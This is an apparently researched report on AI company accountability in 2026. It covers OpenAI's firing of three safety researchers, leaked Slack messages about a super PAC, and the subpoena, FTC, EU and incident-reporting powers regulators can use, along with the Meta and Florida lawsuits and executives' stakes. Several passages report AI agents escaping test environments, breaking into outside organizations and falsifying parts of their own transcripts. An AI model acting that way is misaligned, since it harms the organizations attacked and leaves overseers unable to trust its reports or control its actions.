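Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang helped run the company's program of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal,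 an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

In a statement on October 9, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three fired researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They cited "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, and denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full text. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern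 of misconduct but did not specify the violations.

The researchers deny leaking to The Information, and Greenblatt denies being its source. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argued that the article had harmed their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits. Each gave a different account of the stated reason for dismissal:

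- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' thinking.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked trade secrets. He said he had permission to speak with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.
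- Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and, by her account, failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI's replies to these accounts leave much unexplained. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, but didn't explain what it objected to. The three wrote that colleagues were passing around an allegation about a shared board-level memo, and that nobody at OpenAI had raised the allegation with them.

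The public doesn't know what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, or which written policy applied at the time. Nor does it know who decided to fire them or whether OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal the same way. Because the messages were set to disappear, some of the evidence that might have cleared the researchers or confirmed OpenAI's suspicions may be gone.

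The timing fits both accounts. The researchers had been pressing OpenAI on monitoring for months, but the company was also investigating a real leak about a closely guarded subject. Earlier firings don't settle which account is right. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that in April 2024 OpenAI fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner has said the leak was a pretext and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that he also said OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for. That gave outsiders something specific to judge, which they lack in the 2026 case.

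According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected sharing information with outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three employees.

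Bullock's point covers what the researchers allegedly told outsiders, not their warnings inside OpenAI. For those warnings to be protected, a researcher who sued would have to persuade a court that they had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was violating SB 53, or that losing the ability to monitor its models created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the researcher also showed that the protected warnings had contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired the researcher anyway. A lawsuit could also reveal the internal investigation's findings, although OpenAI might claim privilege over some of them.

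Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily check this, since frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly. But OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty, without revealing anything about the three, by publishing the rules for working with outside groups, which the researchers asked for in their letter. Twenty House Democrats have also asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

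### Slack messages about a political donation

On October 2, 2026, Semafor published a story based on leaked messages from Slack, the chat service OpenAI's staff use at work. The story was about Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Brockman and his wife had given it $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses the messages as evidence of a dispute between staff and leaders over the group.

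Other sources help place the messages in order. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. On June 1, Kwon gave staff a preview of a blog post on the company's political activities. The published version, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, emphasized that OpenAI had not donated to any super PAC and that employees who donated were acting for themselves. By October 1, Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and had called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

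Messages like these can show that a disagreement existed, who took part and what leaders told staff before they told the public. Official sources probably would not have revealed this disagreement, because a court would have had little reason to order the messages released and no incident report would have covered a political donation.

They are weaker evidence of why Brockman changed course. Staff pressure is a plausible reason and fits his remark about a distraction, but he may also have had political or financial reasons he didn't share on Slack. Saying he has "no plans" to donate is also not a promise that he won't. An investigator testing the claim that employees forced him to back down would want to see what he wrote to Altman, Lehane and the super PAC's organizers over the summer.

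A Slack leak also leaves out what people said aloud, such as at the May meeting, and includes only the messages the leaker chose. Staff may also have incomplete information. Some employees welcomed the June post, but Transformer found that it omitted Lehane's role in advising on the creation of Leading the Future. The head of an affiliated group had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied that it or any affiliate had received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said Lehane was no longer involved. An employee's message praising the post's openness would therefore be good evidence of that employee's opinion, but not of the company's relationship with the super PAC.

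### How far should protection reach?

Supporters of wider protection argue that employees see dangers first and that many of those dangers don't involve breaking the law. Senator Chris Coons, a co-sponsor of the federal bill, has said that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers or the public do. Under SB 53, an employee may lawfully warn California's Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. An employee who has warned their boss and the state without result has no protected way to warn anyone else.

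AI developers also have good reason to keep secrets. The design of a leading model is worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments, and nobody can take back a leaked design. When Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees', it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Employees can also be wrong about a danger or know only part of the reason for a decision.

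A 2016 US federal statute allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The recipient can then examine the secret without publishing it. Extending this approach to contractors, and to serious dangers that are not yet illegal, would reduce companies' secrecy only slightly. It would work only if the officials had the expertise to understand the reports and the power to respond.

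The case for protecting public disclosure is strongest when disclosure is a last resort, as in the EU, and when the information is about conduct. The emails in which executives told worried employees that testing had to go ahead quickly probably contained little that a competitor could use. A law could protect an employee who published such an email after an authority had failed to act, without also protecting the release of a model's design.

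That distinction does not hold in disputes like the one over Astra, where the alleged danger lay in the design itself. An employee could not explain to the public why a model was becoming harder to monitor without revealing something about how it worked. An expert regulator or an authorized outside auditor is a better recipient for that kind of warning than a newspaper. But OpenAI and Anthropic still decide what their outside auditors may see, and METR has said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from a later pilot inside the company.

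## What can regulators and legislatures demand?

Several authorities can require a company to hand over internal records before anyone has sued it, and some can question its executives under oath. An attorney general could, for example, demand the emails in which OpenAI's executives answered two worried employees. Authorities can also ask for records without requiring them, and news reports often don't make clear which they have done.

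On August 3, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states sent Altman an early letter about the Hugging Face break-in. It requested but did not require that OpenAI preserve 11 categories of records. The categories included how OpenAI discovered the break-in, earlier intrusions by its models, any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, and the staff who were involved in these matters or knew about them. The employees' emails would fall under the category on concerns.

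The letter did not ask OpenAI to send any of these records, and its legal force is indirect. Courts can punish a party for spoliation, the destruction of or failure to keep evidence it had a duty to preserve. That duty usually begins when the party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and after this letter OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not expected one. The attorneys general based their account of the facts largely on press coverage and Hugging Face's report, so the letter is poor evidence of what happened inside OpenAI.

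Alabama, which had signed the letter, moved to compel disclosure three weeks later. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, data and information. The state is investigating whether OpenAI violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws.

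### The main powers

The table covers the powers in force in December 2026. State laws differ, so the first row describes California's.

| Power | When an authority can use it | What it can demand | If the company refuses | Does the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general's subpoena | To investigate a subject within the office's authority | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | A court can order compliance and punish defiance as contempt | Usually only if the state sues or settles |
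| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) civil investigative demand | When someone may have information relevant to a suspected violation of consumer protection or competition law | Documents, objects, written answers, sworn testimony | As above, in federal court | Usually only if the FTC sues or settles |
| FTC section 6(b) order | For a study, with no suspected violation | Written reports and answers to specific questions | A court order and a small daily fine | Often, as a staff report without company secrets |
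| EU request under Article 91 | To assess whether a developer complies with the AI Act | Documentation the Act requires, and other necessary information | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not automatically |
| EU evaluation under Article 92 | When Article 91 information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code | The same fine | Not automatically |
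| Congressional subpoena | To inform possible legislation or oversight | Documents and sworn testimony | Criminal prosecution or a civil lawsuit | Often, if the committee chooses |

If a company refuses a subpoena in the United States, the agency usually has to ask a court to order compliance before the company faces a penalty. The company can then argue that the demand is too broad or irrelevant to the investigation. The European Commission can impose a fine itself, which the company can then challenge in court.

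### California's investigation

California's Government Code lets the head of a state department issue subpoenas on subjects within the department's authority. The state may investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law, without first having evidence of wrongdoing. But an official who improperly reveals private business information obtained this way commits a misdemeanor. So even if OpenAI gave the state a complete record of who restarted its tests on July 7, the state normally could not publish it as soon as it received it.

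California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The subpoena also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

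Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that the subpoena doesn't mean investigators have found a violation. Bonta said his office was trying to determine whether it could hold OpenAI legally accountable.

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that around the same time, on September 30, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organizations about misaligned activity by its models. The company was already reviewing its models' behavior before the subpoena arrived, so the notices are not evidence of the subpoena's effect.

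### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC is the main US consumer protection agency. Its civil investigative demands work much like subpoenas and must describe the suspected conduct and the law it may have broken. In 2023 the FTC approved a resolution, valid for ten years, that makes it easier for its staff to issue them in AI cases. The New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services* notes that the resolution concerns nonpublic investigations. However, when a company formally asks the FTC to cancel or narrow a demand, the FTC normally publishes the petition and its ruling.

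On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as some marketing materials. Curi (2026) broke the story in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and a spokesperson confirmed the demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC also plans to seek testimony from top executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

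CBS News adds that the FTC could compel the companies to testify before Congress. This seems mistaken, since witnesses under a civil investigative demand testify to the FTC itself, normally in private. The difference matters because an executive's testimony to Congress might be televised the same day.

The FTC's request for marketing materials reflects its need, in a deception case, to compare what a company told consumers with the truth. In an earlier demand, in 2023, the FTC sought OpenAI's advertisements, its public statements about the limitations and risks of its products, and its research on how consumers understood them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. Such requests can reveal that executives knew about a problem when they approved a reassuring statement, but are less likely to reveal why someone restarted an internal test that consumers had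 never heard of.

The public learned of the 2023 demand through a leak. More than three years later, the FTC does not seem to have published any findings from it.

The FTC can also issue orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act for broad studies not tied to a specific law-enforcement case, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* explains. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Its staff published a report a year later. A section 6(b) study is more likely than an enforcement inquiry to lead to publication, but it describes an industry, so the FTC has little reason to identify the executive behind one decision.

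### EU requests for documents

The EU's AI Act gave the European Commission enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Under *Article 91*, the Commission's requests for information must state their legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines. The company's authorized representatives or lawyers supply the answer, and the company is responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. Article 91 does not give officials the right to question the employee who made a decision.

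It is less clear whether a company may ignore the first requests. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent them on August 24 under the title "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes them as legally binding. Mätzler's date is probably right, since his firm represents model developers and he discusses the request's title.

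Under Article 91, a developer "shall supply the information requested", and the European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows a fine for intentionally or negligently failing to do so. The title of Article 91 is confusing because a company may decline a "simple request" under Article 75a of the same Act, although it can be fined for giving a misleading answer. Article 91 has no such voluntary version.

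The August requests went to the major AI companies and concerned security, outside testing and monitoring of models on the market. On November 6 the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organizations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described these questions to reporters in Lisbon. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies changed their practices afterwards.

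Other accounts give an earlier date for questions about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission contacted both companies about them in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story from October 14, also connects the requests to the break-ins and adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. There may have been several rounds of questions, but none of the reported questions was about who at either company approved the tests or decided to continue them.

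Both companies have replied, and a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were assessing the answers. Bloomberg also reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December 2026, though the decision could slip to January.

If it does, the companies may argue that the AI Act does not cover models that are still being tested. Some legal experts take that view, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official answered that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Of the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol was already available, but the research model was not. If a court rejects the Commission's interpretation, the Commission could lose its power to demand records about the research model, the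 records most likely to explain the incident.

### EU access to models and offices

When documents are not enough, the AI Office can examine a model itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the office demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. They can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners were doing. These rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

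That is much more than METR and Redwood Research got when they investigated the Hugging Face agents. Choosing experts is also harder, because the Commission has to consider any contracts an expert had with the developer during at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreements with OpenAI could count against it, even though they gave it relevant experience.

An evaluation is mainly a way to learn about a model. Officials might find that the model can escape from a test environment but not learn whether anyone had warned an executive. They can ask about internal testing and safeguards in a "structured dialogue" before they request access to the model, but Article 92 gives them no right to read executives' messages.

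The new provision in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* is better suited to that. It lets the AI Office inspect business premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations and record their answers. The office can also order a company to retain documents. The provision has been in force since July 27, 2026, when the amendments described in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* took effect.

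However, Article 75a covers AI systems such as chatbots, when the same company or group makes both the system and the underlying model. It doesn't cover models on their own, and it might not cover an internal test of a research model. Inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, so they could visit an office in Dublin but not OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, where the people who ran the tests are more likely to work.

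Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, a company facing a fine can see the case file after it receives the preliminary findings, but anyone who gains access may use the documents only for those proceedings and related ones. The Commission may not disclose business secrets or other confidential information from the file, except what it needs to prove a violation. If the Commission eventually fines OpenAI, its published reasons may therefore contain more about the company's failures than about the people responsible for them.

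### Congress and other legislatures

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject on which Congress could pass a law, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. Refusing to comply can be a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute after the full chamber votes to hold the witness in contempt. The committee can also ask the chamber to authorize a lawsuit to enforce the subpoena.

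Congressional committees may be able to obtain privileged documents that would be difficult to get in a lawsuit. Congress has long maintained that it doesn't have to respect attorney-client privilege, although the courts have not fully settled the question. A determined committee could demand whatever WilmerHale gave OpenAI's board after Altman's firing. It could also publish what it received, since the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work.

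So far Congress seems to have relied on letters. The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman in May 2026 and has opened an investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company's restructuring. That inquiry predates the Hugging Face incident and concerns Altman's business dealings. Greg Casar's letter about the outside investigation was also only a request. Individual members can't issue subpoenas, and the majority party normally controls whether a committee does.

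Legislatures elsewhere can also make records public, as Australia's parliament did after the Medicare breach. But as of early December 2026, no American or European authority appears to have published an internal document that OpenAI handed over in response to demands about the 2026 incidents. That isn't surprising so soon after the demands, and much of the material may never become public.

### California's agreement with OpenAI

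The October 2025 memorandum of understanding between California and OpenAI also entitles Zico Kolter, who observes the company's board meetings, to the information the board gets about AI safety. This gives someone outside the board a way to learn of a risky decision before it takes effect, but neither the state nor the public automatically learns what he sees.

His access also depends on what reaches the board. If nobody told the directors about the compromised service on July 5, he could have attended every meeting and still known nothing about it.

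The memorandum can also help the state indirectly. If Bonta suspected that the company's directors had broken the memorandum's rule on safety decisions by putting a release date before the mission, he would have to find out their reasons, and could justify demanding board papers and messages about them. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the memorandum also requires the Foundation to give the Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources. The committee's budget, staff list and requests for help would be evidence of whether the Foundation had done so.

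California law also lets the Attorney General investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes and require people to testify under oath and produce records. Because the OpenAI Foundation is a charity, this power may reach decisions that the state could not examine at a company like Meta.

### Mandatory incident reports

The powers above depend on officials knowing what to ask. Incident reporting laws are supposed to give them the first notice of an incident. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules. The EU column combines the AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

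| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
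| Main contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | Similar to California's | What happened, the harm, the model's role, the response and an analysis of the causes |
| Publication | Exempt from public records requests; an anonymized annual summary from 2027 | No routine publication of full reports | No routine publication |
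| Must the company name who decided what? | No | No | No |

Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under California's SB 53 depends on how the law defines a "critical safety incident." In the version enacted in 2025, most kinds of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the break-in doesn't fit those. A developer must also report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Some of the agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, which suggests this category applies. OpenAI could argue that the deception did not make a catastrophe more likely. Because the reports are exempt from public records requests, outsiders can't easily find out how the company classified the incident.

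The EU reports contain the most about causes. Under the code, they should include an analysis that covers any failure of the safeguards and any way the model got around them. A good analysis might mention that staff saw a warning in June and let the evaluation continue. But a company could give an accurate account that covers only the technical cause, such as a flaw in the software that connected the test environment to the internet. The code separately requires developers to allocate responsibility for serious risks within the company. An official could compare that allocation with an incident report to work out who should have acted, but this wouldn't show who actually acted.

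Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't help in such cases, and may even encourage companies not to look very hard.

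### *New Mexico v. Meta*

A regulator's inquiry can stay secret for years, but secrecy becomes much harder to maintain once the regulator sues. New Mexico's Attorney General, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. During discovery, the state obtained internal messages about Meta's AI chatbots. The messages became public in a court filing in January 2026, as Reuters reported shortly before the trial.

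The messages date from early 2024. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbot characters who were under 18, and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed with him. According to notes from a February meeting, Mark Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed. In March an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that managers in the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

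These records are unusually helpful for reconstructing a leadership decision. They contain a dated warning, the names of the people who gave it, an alternative staff proposed, and the name of the person who supposedly rejected that alternative. No incident reporting law would have required Meta to disclose any of this.

They are still secondhand evidence about Zuckerberg. The filing included no messages he wrote, and the employee who mentioned his decision had heard about it from managers. Managers sometimes use a chief executive's name to end an argument, so Zuckerberg's own instructions, or testimony from someone who heard them, would be stronger evidence.

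Meta replied that New Mexico had selected documents to give an inaccurate picture. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, pointed out that the same records describe Zuckerberg as wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating under-18 characters for romance. This is a fair objection to any claim that he ignored child safety altogether, but it doesn't answer the allegation that he rejected parental controls.

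An earlier set of Meta documents, containing internal rules, became public through a leak to Reuters instead. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about the rules. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), the documents showed that Meta had authorized its chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. The rules are good evidence of what Meta permitted in writing, while the New Mexico messages are better evidence of which positions people had argued for.

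In March 2026 a jury found that Meta violated New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. The case was mainly about Meta's social networks, so the verdict doesn't settle who made decisions about chatbots. New Mexico and Florida have also rejected an $18 billion settlement of child safety claims against Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. A state that settles early usually gives up the chance to present its evidence in open court.

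### State lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida's suit against OpenAI could bring out similar material. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, names Altman personally as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. This gives Florida a reason to ask what he knew, which might matter less in a suit against the company alone. The state accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT despite internal and external warnings about its risks. A 2025 shooting at Florida State University prompted a separate criminal investigation, and OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting.

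Florida's lawsuit began before the Hugging Face break-in. On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*, the motion cites the break-in and the Medicare breach as evidence that the company can't regulate itself. To oppose the motion, OpenAI may have to file sworn statements about how it supervises its tests, and those would normally be public.

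Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the motion as still under deliberation. Engadget reports that eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI in mid-October for alleged consumer protection violations. If their case survives dismissal, they too can use discovery to ask for internal records.

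## What evidence is there on pay, ownership, budgets and deadlines?

Money or a deadline could explain why OpenAI would release ChatGPT despite warnings, as Florida alleges. But an investigator who wants to show that either one shaped a safety decision needs evidence that:

- someone stood to gain from the money or from meeting the date
- that person took part in the decision and knew what they stood to gain
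- the choice differed from what the company's safety policy required at the time

A financial interest alone is weak evidence about a leader's decisions, because almost every senior person at an AI developer has one. OpenAI's leaders presumably wanted the revenue from GPT-6.1 Astra as much as from any other model, yet they held it back in September 2026. A large stake can also be a reason for caution, since a catastrophe could make it worthless.

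The influence of deadlines is often easier to trace than that of greed because people write dates down. The best evidence so far is the emails in which OpenAI executives told two worried employees that they were testing quickly because of the release schedule. But if no OpenAI policy required closer monitoring of those tests, the deadline influenced the decision without causing anyone to break a rule.

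Sun Journal reported that in 2024 OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before a launch date that leaders had already set. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. Its policy required safety tests but seems to have set no minimum time for them, so OpenAI could have rushed the tests and still complied.

### What OpenAI's executives own

Greg Brockman testified on May 4, 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that he had invested none of his own money. He received a large stake when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019.

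Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted Greg Brockman with a 2017 journal entry that Musk's side had obtained in discovery: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Molo asked why Brockman, who held a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, hadn't given $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman answered that he and others had poured "blood, sweat, and tears" into OpenAI since Musk left, and that his financial interests still came second to its mission (*Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*). When Molo asked whether the stake breached his duty to humanity, Brockman said no, because OpenAI had "created the most well-resourced nonprofit in history" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI said that day that the nonprofit's own stake was worth about $200 billion.

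The journal entry is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while he considered different paths for OpenAI. He wrote it five years before ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence about any later decision to test or release a model. His answer about the nonprofit doesn't show whether he cared more about its wealth or his own, because the same growth made both of them rich and he would probably have wanted it either way.

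Brockman also has financial ties to Sam Altman. In 2017 Altman gave him a stake in the family office that manages Altman's money. The stake was worth $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and Brockman holds shares in two startups that Altman backed. Musk's lawyers argued that these ties may have compromised Brockman's independence. The ties could help explain why he quit in protest when the board fired Altman in 2023, although the board had also just removed him as chair, which was reason enough to leave.

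Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, but Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. His stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The table includes the five companies for which Reuters gave values and a detail from GeekWire about the Reddit deal.

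| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Deal with OpenAI | Altman's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | A 2024 agreement on future energy supplies | He was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Not described | None reported |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging drugs) | $258 million | Not described | None reported |
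| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion of computing | None reported |
| Reddit (social media) | Already sold; worth over $600 million in 2024 | A $200 million data deal in 2024 | The board asked him to take part because he had the most context, and it was to approve the final terms |

Altman also testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. So he had proposed the relationship before he recused himself from the agreement. Board minutes could show when he left the discussion and whether the other directors knew how much of Helion he owned.

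Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 Senate testimony. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman had said he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning an indirect interest through another company. This bears more on his candor than on his motives, since his answer could have been true of shares held in his own name.

Altman's investments raise questions about OpenAI's commercial deals, but their connection to safety is weaker. OpenAI needs more electricity and chips as it grows, so these investments give Altman an indirect interest in its growth. There seems to be no public evidence that any of them affected a decision about a model.

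Ilya Sutskever declined to answer questions about his OpenAI equity at his first deposition, according to Calcalist, so the court ordered a second one. Hemmadi (2025) reports that Musk's lawyers argued Sutskever's financial interest might bias his testimony. At trial, they tried unsuccessfully to have the judge treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake, a status that would normally have let them ask leading questions (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

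In November 2023, Sutskever helped to fire Altman, which put OpenAI's value at risk, and within days he supported Altman's return. If he already held his stake in the company, as seems likely, he had the same financial interest both times, so the stake explains little about his decisions.

### The Superalignment computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it aimed to solve the problem in four years and was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute means computing power, mainly time on specialized chips. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

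In the announcement, OpenAI based the pledge on the computing power it had secured by July 2023. On another page, which ConductAtlas reproduces, OpenAI wrote that it was "committing 20% of our compute", an amount that would grow with the company. Quartz reported in 2024 that, according to one person, OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20% or 5% a year for four years.

The difference is large. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 300 a year later.

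| Meaning of the pledge | Units for the team a year later | Share of OpenAI's computing power by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year of the July 2023 amount | 5 | 1.7% |
| 20% every year of the July 2023 amount | 20 | 6.7% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has | 60 | 20% |

Half a dozen sources familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment. They said leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total budget never came close to 20%. Quartz reported that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that OpenAI had declined its requests for chips beyond its budget. According to Wccftech, Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

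The New Yorker's 2026 investigation gave a more exact figure for the team's share, 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That would be far below the pledge on the broader interpretations, but it could satisfy the narrowest one if OpenAI's computing power had grown fast enough. OpenAI could also have planned to give the team most of its share in later years, but it disbanded the team after ten months.

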